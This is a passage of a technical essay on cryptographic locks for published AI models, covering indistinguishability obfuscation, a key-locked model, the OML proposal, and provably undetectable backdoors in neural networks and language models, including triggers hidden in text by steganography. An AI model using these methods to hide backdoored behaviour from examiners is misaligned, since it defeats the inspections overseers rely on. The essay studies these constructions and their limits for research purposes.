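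However, refuting the argument for impossibility does not show how to build a lock. In 2014, Bitansky and colleagues could cite VBB obfuscators for only a few restricted and mostly simple classes of programs, and they described the boundary between what can and cannot be obfuscated as poorly understood. Point functions and compute-and-compare programs return nothing on almost every input, so they are very unlike a chatbot. A developer who claims VBB for a filtered model would need a proof for that model or for a class that contains it, and none of these theorems provides one.

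Barak and colleagues concluded that research on general-purpose obfuscation should abandon the virtual black box (VBB) and look for weaker definitions. They proposed one that compares two scrambled programs with each other and does not refer to queries. Their counterexamples do not rule it out. When a clean S exists, the argument that VBB would give an ideal filter relies only on this weaker definition.

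## Indistinguishability obfuscation and the key-locked model

The weaker definition that Barak and colleagues proposed is indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). An obfuscator satisfies it if, for any two programs of the same size that compute the same function, no efficient adversary who sees an obfuscated version of one can tell which program it came from. In theory, iO is strong enough to build a key-locked model, even though its definition doesn't mention any secret that the obfuscator has to hide.

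### Why the impossibility proof does not apply

An indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient randomised algorithm $\mathrm{iO}$ whose output agrees with the original circuit on every input. For any two circuits $C_0$ and $C_1$ of equal size that compute the same function, and for every efficient adversary $A$,

$$\bigl|\Pr[A(\mathrm{iO}(C_0))=1]-\Pr[A(\mathrm{iO}(C_1))=1]\bigr|$$

must be negligible. For example, one circuit might compute $(a+b)\times c$ and the other $a\times c+b\times c$, with dummy gates to make the sizes equal. After obfuscation, nobody can tell which formula the programmer used.

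The proof against VBB relies on two programs, $C$ and the dummy $Z$, that only someone with the code can tell apart. Telling them apart does not violate iO, because iO applies only to programs that agree on every input, and $C$ and $Z$ give different results on the secret input $a$.

With unlimited time, iO is easy. The obfuscator goes through all circuits in a fixed order, starting with the smallest, and outputs the first one that computes the same function as the original, so equivalent circuits have identical obfuscations. Goldwasser and Rothblum (2007), in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation*, point out that this search would be fast if P = NP, meaning that every puzzle whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. A proof that efficient iO is impossible would therefore prove that P ≠ NP, which nobody has done. This makes an impossibility theorem like the one for VBB very unlikely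 in the near future.

### As good as any program of the same size

It is unclear what iO hides, because the smallest equivalent circuit might reveal a great deal about the original. Goldwasser and Rothblum addressed this with a second definition, best-possible obfuscation. It requires that for every efficient learner $L$ that extracts something from an obfuscated program, there is an efficient simulator that extracts the same thing from any other program with the same function and size, even an unobfuscated one.

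They proved that an efficient obfuscator satisfies this definition exactly when it satisfies iO. One direction takes only a few lines. Let $C_1$ and $C_2$ be equivalent programs of equal size. The simulator receives $C_2$, obfuscates it, and runs $L$ on the result. By iO, the scrambled $C_2$ is indistinguishable from the scrambled $C_1$, so $L$ must produce indistinguishable results from both. (The obfuscator has to be efficient because the simulator runs it.)

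Anything a weight holder can extract from $\mathrm{iO}(C)$, they could also extract from every other program of the same size as $C$ that computes the same function, including the one that reveals the least. The developer does not need to know what that program looks like. Padding $C$ with dummy gates strengthens the guarantee by extending the comparison to larger programs.

A best-possible obfuscation may still hide very little. Goldwasser and Rothblum consider simple programs that read their input once, from left to right, with very little memory. Every function in this class has a unique smallest program that is quick to find, and publishing this program is a perfect best-possible obfuscation within the class. But if the function is a password check, anyone can read the password from the smallest program. A more complicated circuit can hide the password, as obfuscators for point functions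 do.

Goldwasser and Rothblum also showed that if iO could hold against attackers with unlimited computing power, even just for very simple logical formulas, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. This would contradict much of what researchers believe about computational difficulty. Any general iO scheme must therefore rely on some problem being hard to solve.

### What iO rests on and what it costs

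Barak and colleagues defined iO in 2001 but gave no efficient construction. *One-Way Functions and (Im)perfect Obfuscation* credits Garg and colleagues with the first candidate, in 2013. It used multilinear graded encodings, which allow limited arithmetic on hidden numbers. These encodings were new and poorly understood, and cryptanalysts later broke several schemes of this kind.

In 2020 Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed iO from four assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other purposes. The first is learning with errors, which also underlies lockable obfuscation. The second is a related problem in which only a few of the equations contain errors, which can be large. The third concerns pairings, a kind of multiplication on elliptic curves, and the fourth is that secure PRGs exist in which each output bit depends on only a few bits of the key. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors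 in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) call the construction a breakthrough. Most cryptographers now expect that iO exists, but the proof needs all four assumptions to hold against attackers with considerably more than polynomial time. A large quantum computer would also break the pairing assumption.

*Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025; latest revision June 2026) describes iO as still far from practical. Recent schemes build iO from functional encryption by running the encryption algorithm repeatedly, once for each input bit. Diamond iO replaces this procedure with matrix products, which the researchers estimate makes the step at least $2^{118}$ (about $3\times 10^{35}$) times faster. The factor is so large mainly because the earlier procedure was so slow. The new step takes less than $10^{-31}$ per cent of the estimated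 total running time. Almost all of the rest is spent on decryption, which the change does not speed up.

The faster scheme also relies on less familiar assumptions. Two are variants of learning with errors, one of which the paper introduces. Suegami and colleagues explain why a known attack does not apply to the new variant, but other cryptographers have had little time to look for other attacks. For general circuits, their proof also relies on an idealised model.

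Implementations are at an early stage. The *Machina iO* roadmap from PSE, a research group in the Ethereum project, lists obfuscation for inputs of at least 64 bits (eight typed characters) among its aims for 2026. It gives overall progress as 10%.

Obfuscating a language model would be a far larger job, even if each gate required little computation. At $10^{13}$ gates per word, a plain list of the gates at one byte each would fill 10 terabytes before any obfuscation, compared with 16 gigabytes for the weights. Much of that list would repeat, because a model performs the same operations for every word. *On Succinct Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs* (Jain, Jin and colleagues) reports that cryptographers can now obfuscate a program with loops so that the result's size grows with the length of the input, not with the running time. *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO* (Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues,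 2026) obtains a related form from a weaker kind of iO than earlier constructions needed. These are theoretical results about size and assumptions, so they do not show that anyone could run an obfuscated language model in a reasonable time.

### From a network to a circuit and back

The theory of iO deals with circuits, but a developer wants to publish a neural network. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that if iO exists for Boolean circuits, then neural networks can be obfuscated too. Their procedure converts the network into a circuit, applies iO, and converts the obfuscated circuit back into a network.

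The first conversion rounds each input to $k$ binary digits and expresses the network's arithmetic as logic gates. If the network's output changes by at most $L$ times any change in the input, the circuit's output differs from the network's by at most $L/2^k$. With $L = 1000$ and $k = 30$, the error is below one millionth.

The conversion back uses ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If $a$ and $b$ are bits, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ computes "$a$ AND $b$", and $1-a$ computes "NOT $a$". Reading the binary digits of an input is harder, because the first digit after the point jumps from 0 to 1 as a number passes one half, and the output of a ReLU network cannot jump. Kalavasis and colleagues solve this by running the network on $2n+1$ slightly shifted copies of its $n$ inputs. At least $n+2$ of the copies are far enough from any jump for the digits to be correct,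 so the network can take the median of the results. A language model doesn't need this step, because its input is a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) from a finite list, which a circuit can represent exactly.

The obfuscated file is technically a neural network, but the original layers are gone, and the new weights describe how scrambled logic gates connect to each other. The holder can run it and read every number in it, but would have trouble fine-tuning it to a new task in the usual way, since the weights no longer represent anything the model learned.

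### The key lock, step by step

Suppose a developer has both H and S. For any 256-bit string $y$, let $P_y$ be the program

$$P_y(k,x)=\begin{cases} H(x) & \text{if } \mathrm{PRG}(k)=y\\ S(x) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $k$ is a 128-bit string that the user types in, and the PRG stretches 128 bits into 256. The developer draws a random key $k^*$, computes $y=\mathrm{PRG}(k^*)$, publishes $\mathrm{iO}(P_y)$ and gives $k^*$ to approved users. Anyone who enters $k^*$ gets answers from H. With any other key the file behaves like S, except in the unlikely event that this key produces the same $y$.

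Without obfuscation, this would be the naive password lock, because the holder could delete the comparison with $y$. The proof that iO prevents this deletion has two steps, which together replace the published file with one that does not contain H.

1. Replace $y$ with a truly random 256-bit string $r$. Suppose an attacker could tell $\mathrm{iO}(P_y)$ from $\mathrm{iO}(P_r)$. Someone with a 256-bit string $z$ of unknown origin could then build $P_z$, obfuscate it and show it to the attacker, whose verdict would reveal whether $z$ came from the PRG. The security of the PRG rules this out.
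2. Replace $P_r$ with S. There are $2^{128}$ keys and $2^{256}$ strings, so the chance that any key at all produces $r$ is at most $2^{128}/2^{256}=2^{-128}$, or about $3\times10^{-39}$. In every other case the condition $\mathrm{PRG}(k)=r$ is false whatever the user enters. H is still in the program, but no input reaches it. $P_r$ therefore computes the same function as $S'$, a version of S that ignores the key and has enough dummy gates to match the size of $P_r$. By iO, nobody can tell the scrambled versions of $P_r$ and $S'$ apart.

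Adding up the two steps, any efficient test distinguishes the published file from $\mathrm{iO}(S')$ with an advantage of at most

$$\varepsilon_{\mathrm{PRG}}+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{iO}}+2^{-128},$$

where the first two terms are the best advantages that such a test can have against the PRG and against iO. Both are negligible.

This is secure in the lock game for the same reason as the encrypted add-on. Anyone who has S can make $\mathrm{iO}(S')$, so the published file gives an attacker without the key at most a negligible advantage over someone who holds only S.

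The proof depends on $y$ being sufficiently longer than the key. If the PRG stretched 128 bits into only 192, the chance that a random string had a key would be $2^{-64}$, about $5\times10^{-20}$, which is still tiny but far larger than with the longer $y$. If $y$ were as short as the key, a large share of strings would have keys, so the branch containing H would often stay reachable and the second step would fail. An ordinary one-way function can have this problem, so the proof needs a PRG even though either would keep the key secret.

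The PRG requires few assumptions beyond iO. Efficient iO alone does not guarantee one, because if P = NP then iO exists and PRGs do not. But Komargodski and colleagues show that iO yields one-way functions, which are enough to build a PRG, as long as some problem in NP is hard for efficient randomised algorithms, even if only on rare instances.

Kalavasis and colleagues published essentially this argument as a way for a dishonest company to hide a backdoor in an obfuscated model. Reading it as a capability lock, and connecting it to the lock game, is a derivation from their proof and not a theorem that they state. (Their printed proof writes $\mathrm{PRG}(r)$ in places where it needs $r$ itself, and it omits the padding to equal size. Both are easy to repair.)

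The proof holds even if H and S disagree on every prompt, because once the branch containing H is unreachable, the program runs only S. The two models can therefore come from separate training runs and answer ordinary prompts differently, so the result depends less on the idealised sister models than it first appears to.

### What the lock is worth

Against outsiders, this lock is as secure as the encrypted add-on but has enormously more overhead. Both protect the capability only as well as deleting it would, so neither slows relearning. An outsider can run the public part of the model and collect its answers. If S is also available as an ordinary file, they can fine-tune it without touching the locked part.

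Obfuscation does give the developer two advantages over the add-on. First, an outsider cannot tell whether the file contains a locked capability, since it is indistinguishable from an obfuscated S. The add-on includes a large encrypted block, which suggests a locked capability unless the developer attaches a block of noise to every release. Second, approved users can run H with $\mathrm{iO}(P_y)$ without directly receiving its weights, whereas decrypting the add-on gives them H as an ordinary file. By the result of Goldwasser and Rothblum, the obfuscated file reveals no more about those weights than any equivalent program of the same size would.

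That may protect the developer's intellectual property, but it does little for safety. An approved user can publish $k^*$, and anyone with a copy of the file can then use it to get answers to dangerous questions. The developer cannot change the key in files that people have already downloaded.

If each approved user had a separate key, the developer could tell whose key had been posted on a public forum. The program would contain a list of strings $y_1,\dots,y_m$ and run H if the user's key produces any of them. The proof still works, and with 1,000 users the chance that any of the random replacement strings has a key is about $3\times10^{-36}$. However, a leaker could avoid being traced by fixing their key inside the program, obfuscating the result again and sharing that. The programs made from different users' keys all compute H and have the same size, so iO would also hide the leaker's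 identity.

### When iO protects a built-in filter

The argument that VBB would give an ideal built-in filter also works with iO. Suppose the program $F$, which contains H and its filter, computes exactly the same function as S. If the developer pads the smaller program to the size of the larger, then $\mathrm{iO}(F)$ and $\mathrm{iO}(S)$ are indistinguishable. The holder cannot remove the filter in any useful sense, because anything they could gain from $\mathrm{iO}(F)$ they could also gain from S.

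The developer doesn't have to find S, because best-possible obfuscation compares $\mathrm{iO}(F)$ with every equivalent program of its size, whether or not anyone has written it. A developer who can't train a clean model can therefore still release a filtered one with the same guarantee, as long as a clean program exists and the padding is large enough to cover it.

The existence of that program is a strong assumption, because the program must agree with $F$ on every prompt, including H's mistakes and exact choice of words, without containing the dangerous ability in usable form. Separately trained networks do not agree that exactly, and iO's guarantee does not cover programs that are only close, such as the modular models of Roland and colleagues. The key lock avoids this problem because its file contains S itself.

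In some cases, there is probably no clean program. For example, Alice's mail program might decrypt every message but show only those about travel. If the encryption scheme requires the whole secret key to read any message, a program that shows travel mail correctly seems to need that key, and iO might not hide it. But if the scheme can issue a restricted key for travel messages alone, a clean program exists and iO protects the filter. Similarly, a model might answer questions about vaccines using the same knowledge of viruses that it would need to answer dangerous questions. Every program of similar size that gave those vaccine answers might then contain that knowledge, and $\mathrm{iO}(F)$ would hide it no better than they do.

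### The OML proposal

*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) is the most developed proposal for locking published models with cryptography. Its aim is commercial. Anyone may download the model and run it on their own computer, but it gives good answers only to prompts the owner has authorised.

In their definition, a user with a prompt $x$ first sends the owner a short code $h(x)$ computed from it. The owner uses a secret key to make a token $p_x$ from that code and returns it. Given the prompt and a valid token, the published model must answer almost as well as the original model $M$ and take at most a stated proportion longer to run. With an invalid token, its answer must be clearly worse. Cheng and colleagues then define two security games. In both, the attacker has the published model's complete file and can obtain tokens for $N$ prompts. The attacker wins the first by producing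 a model that answers new prompts about as well as $M$ without tokens, and the second by producing a working token for a new prompt.

Their first theorem states that no scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited tokens. If the number of possible prompts is finite, such an attacker can request a token for each one and write down all the answers. The table would need $10^{500}$ rows for even short prompts, so the theorem rules out absolute security without saying much about real attackers. (A separate theorem relates the number of authorised answers to how well an attacker can copy the model.)

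Their second theorem is the one that matters for capability locks. It states that if iO exists for the relevant models and nobody can forge the tokens, then a scheme exists that is secure in both games. The construction in the appendix is the program

$$C(x,p)=\begin{cases} M(x) & \text{if } p \text{ is a valid signature on } h(x)\\ \mathrm{Noise}(x) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\mathrm{Noise}$ gives useless answers. The owner publishes $\mathrm{iO}(C)$.

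The proof for the second game is sound but does not depend on obfuscation. An attacker who finds a working token for a new prompt has forged a signature, which would be just as hard if the program were not obfuscated.

The proof for the first game has a gap because it assumes that someone can build a program with an inseparable signature check, which is what the theorem is supposed to settle. Cheng and colleagues compare $C$ with a program $C_1$ that computes the same function but mixes the check thoroughly into the model's calculations. By iO, an attack that removes the check from $\mathrm{iO}(C)$ would also work on $\mathrm{iO}(C_1)$. They call this a contradiction because they take the check in $C_1$ to be inseparable by construction. But if every program that computes this function lets an attacker recover $M$, the attack works on both without contradicting iO. The argument does establish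 that $\mathrm{iO}(C)$ is secure if some equivalent program of the same size is.

Cheng and colleagues present iO as a theoretical reference point, not something to deploy. They compare five practical constructions, summarised below. The software obfuscation row covers ordinary methods for making code hard to read, which have no security proof.

| Construction | Resistance to someone with the file | Extra running cost | What it relies on |
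|---|---|---|---|
| Software obfuscation | Low | Negligible | The code being hard to understand |
| Secure hardware | Strong | Moderate | Trust in the chip maker |
| Homomorphic encryption | Strong | Very high | Standard cryptographic assumptions |
| Mixture of the above | Partial | Depends on the mixture | All the parts used |
| Fingerprinting (OML 1.0) | Partial | Low | Fear of being caught and fined |

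With homomorphic encryption, the user's computer runs the encrypted model on an encrypted prompt, and the owner decrypts the answer if the user has a valid token. Cheng and colleagues estimate that this often takes 1,000 to 100,000 times as long as ordinary computation. A reply that normally takes ten seconds would take from about three hours to eleven and a half days.

The implemented scheme, OML 1.0, trains secret question-and-answer pairs into the model so that inspectors can recognise it when a company offers it to customers without paying. It does not prevent unauthorised use. Recognising the model may be enough to enforce licence fees, but it would not stop somebody from asking the model for a dangerous recipe in private.

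### Programs that differ only where nobody can look

The method used for the key lock does not repair the second OML theorem, because $C$ does not compute the same function as a clean program that always returns $\mathrm{Noise}(x)$. Every prompt has at least one valid signature, and $C$ returns the real answer when given both. An outsider cannot find such a signature, but iO requires the two programs to agree on every input.

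A stronger notion, differing-inputs obfuscation, covers this case. It requires the scrambled versions of two programs to be indistinguishable whenever no efficient adversary, given both programs, can find an input on which they differ. It would complete the proof against an attacker who has no tokens, because that attacker would have to forge a signature to find such an input.

There is serious doubt that differing-inputs obfuscation is achievable in general. *On the Implausibility of Differing-Inputs Obfuscation* (Garg, Gentry and colleagues, 2014) considers two programs that check a signature. If the signature is valid, one outputs 0 and the other outputs 1. The attacker also receives a third program, which contains the signing key. This program takes any program as input, signs a short digest of its code, runs it on the signature and outputs only the resulting bit. The attacker can therefore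 give it an obfuscated version of either original program and learn which one it is without ever seeing a signature. If the third program can be obfuscated well enough to keep the signatures hidden, general differing-inputs obfuscation cannot exist.

This resembles the proof against VBB, in which an attacker also runs one program on another. The extra program is again contrived, and no model owner would publish their signing key in such a form. The result is a reason to distrust any method that claims to work for all programs and all extra data. It does not break a signature lock whose users receive only the file, but no general theorem covers that case, so a developer would have to assume the lock is secure.

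A different design, by Kalavasis and colleagues, avoids the assumption for outsiders. Its hidden branch opens only if the user enters both a key $k$ with $\mathrm{PRG}(k)=y$ and a valid signature on the prompt. Replacing $y$ with a random string makes the combined condition impossible to meet, however many valid signatures exist, so ordinary iO is enough, as in the simple key lock.

Neither iO nor differing-inputs obfuscation directly limits what approved users can extract, because these users know $k$ and have signatures for some prompts, which gives them inputs on which the locked and clean programs differ. A proof might instead disable the tokens for one prompt at a time and show that each change is hard to detect. But the small chances of detection add up over all possible prompts. With $10^{500}$ prompts, the chance at each step would have to be well below $10^{-500}$, so the developer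 would need much larger security parameters for an obfuscator that is already too slow to run.

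## Undetectable backdoors in neural networks

Obfuscation hides a capability by replacing the whole model with scrambled code, which is far too slow for a language model. Developers would much rather hide it in the weights of an ordinary network. The closest results concern backdoors, which are behaviours that a dishonest trainer builds into a model and can later switch on with a secret. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that weights can carry some backdoors that no efficient algorithm can detect, even by reading all the weights. This does not show that weights can hide a dangerous skill in the same way, because most of these backdoors hide something much smaller.

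### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for deciding loan applications. The model does well on the bank's test data. But the company has kept a secret that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount. The company can sell this service to applicants.

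In their definition, an honest procedure $\mathrm{Train}$ produces a model $h$ that labels every input $+1$ or $-1$. The dishonest trainer has two algorithms. $\mathrm{Backdoor}$ produces a model $\tilde h$ and a key, and $\mathrm{Activate}$ uses the key to turn any input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$ that gets the opposite label. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient examiner can tell $\tilde h$ from $h$ with more than a negligible advantage. It is black-box undetectable if this holds for examiners who can only query the model, and white-box undetectable if it also holds for examiners who read the weights, which is much harder to achieve.

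Undetectability is always defined by comparison with what $\mathrm{Train}$ would have produced, and this limits safety testing. Many classifiers have adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the model mislabel them. Suppose a training method is guaranteed to produce models without adversarial examples. If that method has an undetectable backdoor, there are also models in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test can distinguish them from the robust ones.

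Goldwasser and colleagues define a separate property, non-replicability. A backdoor is non-replicable if someone who has seen many inputs together with their activated versions still cannot activate a new input. The corresponding concern for a capability lock is whether one leaked prompt reveals the key.

### A signature check beside the model

The simplest construction works for any model and assumes only that one-way functions exist. The dishonest trainer treats part of each input as a message and another part, such as the least significant digits, as a possible signature on it. A signature verifier runs alongside the original model and overrides its output if the signature is valid.

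Someone who only sends queries has a negligible chance of finding a valid signature, so the backdoor is black-box undetectable. Reading the weights does not help them trigger it either, because the weights contain only the public verification key. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no efficient procedure can find any input on which the original and backdoored models differ. The backdoor is also non-replicable, since old signatures do not help anyone forge a new one.

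However, an examiner who reads the weights can see that the check is there. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it, but they show that it can be small, fitting into a four-layer network for some lattice-based signature schemes. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, consider the check easy to discover by inspection.

Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues built a related backdoor for language models in 2024. According to Eggen and colleagues, the backdoor uses cryptographic functions compiled directly into the weights of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. No efficient attacker can make the model show the hidden behaviour, even with full access to the weights, but the backdoor is not fully white-box undetectable.

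If the weights contain H behind a recognisable signature check, someone who holds the weights can bypass the check and run H directly, as with the naive password lock. The backdoor then fails as a capability lock against that person, even though nobody without the key can find a prompt that unlocks H.

### Hiding the key in the random numbers

To defeat an examiner who reads the weights, the backdoored weights themselves must look honest. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this for random Fourier features, a method that trains only the last layer of a small network. The model is

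$$h(x)=\mathrm{sign}\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

Here $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries in $g_i$ and $x$. The entries of each $g_i$ are drawn independently from a normal distribution, and training adjusts only the $w_i$.

The dishonest trainer draws the $g_i$ from a slightly different distribution. Along one secret direction, the vectors cluster in thin, evenly spaced layers, which cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". In every other direction they look normal. Because of this spacing, adding the key to an input shifts each $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ by almost exactly a whole number plus one half, which reverses the sign of each cosine. The sum therefore changes sign too, whatever the $w_i$ are.

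Finding the layers without knowing the direction is the continuous learning-with-errors problem. It is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices, and much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on that lattice problem being hard. The proof holds even if the trainer reveals the training data and the random numbers. The change to the input can also be small. With $d=10{,}000$ input coordinates, the theorem allows changing about $d^{1/4}=10$ of them, whereas natural adversarial examples typically require a change of length around $\sqrt d=100$.

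The trainer tampers only with the random number generator, so the backdoor could still be there even if a client demanded and received a cryptographic proof that the trainer ran the agreed program on the agreed data. The proof would also have to cover where the random numbers came from.

A second construction applies to networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units. Without a backdoor, the weight vectors come from the normal distribution $\mathcal N(0,I)$, which has the same spread in every direction. The backdoor changes this distribution to $\mathcal N(0,I+\theta vv^{\top})$, which has a slightly larger spread along a secret direction $v$ that involves only a few coordinates. Detecting such a direction is the sparse PCA problem.

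Its difficulty follows from the planted clique conjecture. Suppose any two people in a random network of $n$ people know each other with probability one half, and someone secretly introduces $k$ of them to one another. The conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can notice this if $k$ is sufficiently far below $\sqrt n$. Eggen and colleagues point out that this guarantee is weaker than usual in cryptography, because the examiner's advantage shrinks towards zero as the network grows but is not negligible.

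Both of these backdoors are easy to copy. Activating either one adds a fixed vector to the input, so anyone who sees an input before and after activation can find the key by subtracting one from the other.

A more basic flaw of the random Fourier feature backdoor is that, although undetectable, it does not give its owner the exclusive power that a lock is meant to provide. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) observes that Goldwasser and colleagues did not check whether people without the key can do just as well. In this construction, an efficient attacker without the key can find stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor provides.

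### Obfuscated models and hidden messages in text

Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor can be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that it can, for any training method, if iO and one-way functions exist. They use the PRG argument behind the key-locked model and add a signature on the input, so that an input that activates the backdoor does not reveal how to make another.

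The backdoor is undetectable only if the honest company also obfuscates its models. If other developers publish ordinary weights, a file of scrambled logic gates is conspicuous, whether or not it has a backdoor. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that companies have good reasons to obfuscate, such as protecting their methods and the private information in their training data. Bogdanov and colleagues consider these honest models contrived.

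Extending the result to language models requires a way to hide a signature in text. An applicant can put one in the unimportant digits of a financial record, but a sentence has no such digits. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore assume access to a steganographic function, which hides a message in text that still reads normally. The attacker rewrites the prompt with this function, and the model extracts the message and checks it. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

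### A backdoor that unlimited computing power cannot reveal

So far, an examiner with enough time could have found the backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues prove a result that holds even against unlimited computing power. The network has to meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input, a list of $n$ numbers, by an $m\times n$ matrix $A$ of independent normal random numbers. It compresses the input, so $m$ is much smaller than $n$, and training leaves it unchanged.
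- The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, which means that they stretch or shrink the distance between any two points only within fixed limits.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The backdoor is a list $z$ of $n$ entries, each $+1$ or $-1$, for which $Az$ is almost zero. Adding $z$ to an input $x$ changes every coordinate but hardly changes the output, because $A(x+z)=Ax+Az$ is almost the same as $Ax$. This produces a collision between two different inputs, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, in which a small change to the input has a large effect. A collision could, for example, make a recognition system treat two different items as the same.

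Bogdanov and colleagues measure a backdoor's strength by comparing collisions. They divide the smallest output distance that an efficient attacker can achieve without $z$ by the largest distance between the outputs for $x$ and $x+z$. If the result is above 1, the key is worth having. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their theorem gives

$$\text{distance}\lesssim\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}},\qquad \text{strength}\gtrsim\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\;\beta}.$$

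The distance is the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models, which is the largest advantage any test can have in telling them apart, however long it runs. The number $\beta$ measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. The lower bound on strength assumes that certain lattice problems are hard.

An examiner with unlimited computing power can search for $z$, but finding such a vector doesn't prove that the matrix has a backdoor. There are $2^n$ candidates, so an honestly generated matrix almost always has such vectors too. The trainer's only advantage is already knowing one, because they chose $z$ first and then drew a matrix that nearly cancels it.

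Drawing the matrix this way introduces a slight bias, because a matrix with twice as many suitable vectors is twice as likely to come up. Most of the proof shows that the number of suitable vectors, $N(A)$, varies little between random matrices. The average of $N(A)^2$ is only about $1+\tfrac{m}{n}\log\tfrac{n}{m}$ times the square of the average of $N(A)$, up to constants and a term that vanishes as $m$ grows. The closer this ratio is to 1, the closer the backdoored matrices are to honest ones.

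With $n=1000$ and $m=50$, the matrix has 50,000 entries. In an honest matrix, the sum of their squares is 50,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100{,}000}\approx316$. A backdoored matrix has almost no component along $z$, which lowers the average by about 1 for each of the 50 rows, to 49,950. An examiner can add up the squares and call the matrix backdoored if the total is below 49,975. The examiner would then flag about 53% of backdoored matrices and 47% of honest ones, an advantage of about 6 percentage points.

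For a single model, that is hardly better than tossing a coin, but it is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. The advantage shrinks only in proportion to $\sqrt{m/n}$. With $m=50$, reducing it tenfold takes $n=100{,}000$, and reducing it to $2^{-128}$ would take an $n$ of about $5\times10^{77}$. The same examiner could also add up the totals from 400 independent matrices, either all honest or all backdoored, and be right about 94% of the time.

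The guaranteed strength is low at this size. The numerator is $2^{20}$, or about a million, and dividing it by $\sqrt{50{,}000}\approx224$ gives about 4,700. The later layers reduce this further. A common activation function, the leaky ReLU, usually multiplies negative numbers by 0.01, so each use can reduce the bound by a factor of 100. Two such reductions bring 4,700 down to about 0.5, which guarantees nothing, even before accounting for the constants that the theorem leaves unspecified. The result is about large networks. For example, if $m=\sqrt n$ and the depth is $n^{1/4}$, the strength grows exponentially with $m$.

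To demonstrate the backdoor, Bogdanov and colleagues trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing. The network turned each picture into a list of numbers, from which a simple classifier identified the type of clothing with about 89% accuracy. When they added the backdoor vector to a picture of an ankle boot, the list for the altered picture was much closer to the list for the original than the list for another ankle boot was.

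They also tested how hard it is to find a collision without the key. For matrices with $n=100$ and $m=10$, 20 or 30, the planted vector gave an $Az$ of length around $10^{-10}$. The shortest lengths found by three search algorithms were 0.03, 0.09 and 0.13. This suggests a strength of around $10^9$.

The theorem does not cover backdoors as strong as these. At $m=30$, $2^{n/m}$ is only about 10. An honest matrix of this size almost certainly shrinks no vector this much, so an examiner with unlimited computing power could recognise the backdoored one by searching. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient examiners would still fail, but they leave the question open. The rows of one such backdoored matrix passed a standard test for normality.

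### Backdoors in trained classifiers

These white-box constructions, except for the obfuscated models, hide the key in weights that are random by design. Most weights in a released model come from training, and nobody can write down their distribution, so it is unclear what a backdoored model should be indistinguishable from.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) add random noise to some weights in the last layers of a trained image classifier and hide a sparse signal in the noise. Their proof compares this backdoored model with a reference they construct by adding only the noise to the same classifier. If the original classifier is confident enough in its labels, the noise does not change any of them, so the reference is clean. Telling the backdoored model from the reference is at least as hard as sparse PCA.

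They tested nine combinations of architecture and image collection. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the trigger produced the chosen label more than 93% of the time. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 means no better than guessing.

Eggen and colleagues object that no ordinary training run produces the noisy reference model. Choudhary and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that it doesn't matter, because a sound detector must give the same result for two models that label every input identically. Their argument is reasonable if the detector only has to judge behaviour. But the resulting claim is weaker than undetectability as originally defined, because an examiner who knows that honest developers don't add noise may find the noise itself suspicious.

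Accuracy is a more practical clue. The backdoored classifiers were between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 than the originals. With 1,000 test images, the margin of error is only a point or two, so an examiner who knew the original accuracy could notice the larger drops. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only requires the examiner's advantage in detecting the backdoor to vanish as the layers become wider, but the guarantee may mean little for networks of the size tested.

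Eggen and colleagues avoid adding noise by amplifying a direction that the network already uses to separate two classes. In one test on images of blood cells, the backdoored model labeled altered pictures of one cell type as another 96% of the time, compared with 19% for the clean model. In other cases, the backdoor made little difference. The clean model already labeled altered pictures of cars as trucks 91% of the time, and the backdoored model did so 95% of the time.

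They conjecture that their backdoor is undetectable but do not prove it. A proof would probably need a mathematical description of trained weights, which does not exist. They also assume that the examiner has no clean model for comparison and cannot train one. This assumption is plausible for a bank that outsources its training, but less so for someone who holds the weights and has the developer's earlier releases.

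### From a hidden trigger to a hidden skill

White-box undetectability would be more than enough for a capability lock. If the locked file is indistinguishable from one that anybody could make from S, it is secure in the lock game for the same reason the encrypted add-on is. Black-box undetectability is not enough for this argument, because the attacker in the lock game reads and edits the weights.

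A developer announces a lock, whereas the owner of a backdoor wants nobody to suspect that it exists. The argument still holds after the announcement, because it applies to attackers who know that the file contains a locked skill and how the developer locked it. Announcing the lock also removes two of the objections above, because the developer can openly publish an obfuscated or noisy file even if other developers don't. The argument only requires that an outsider could have made the comparison file from S.

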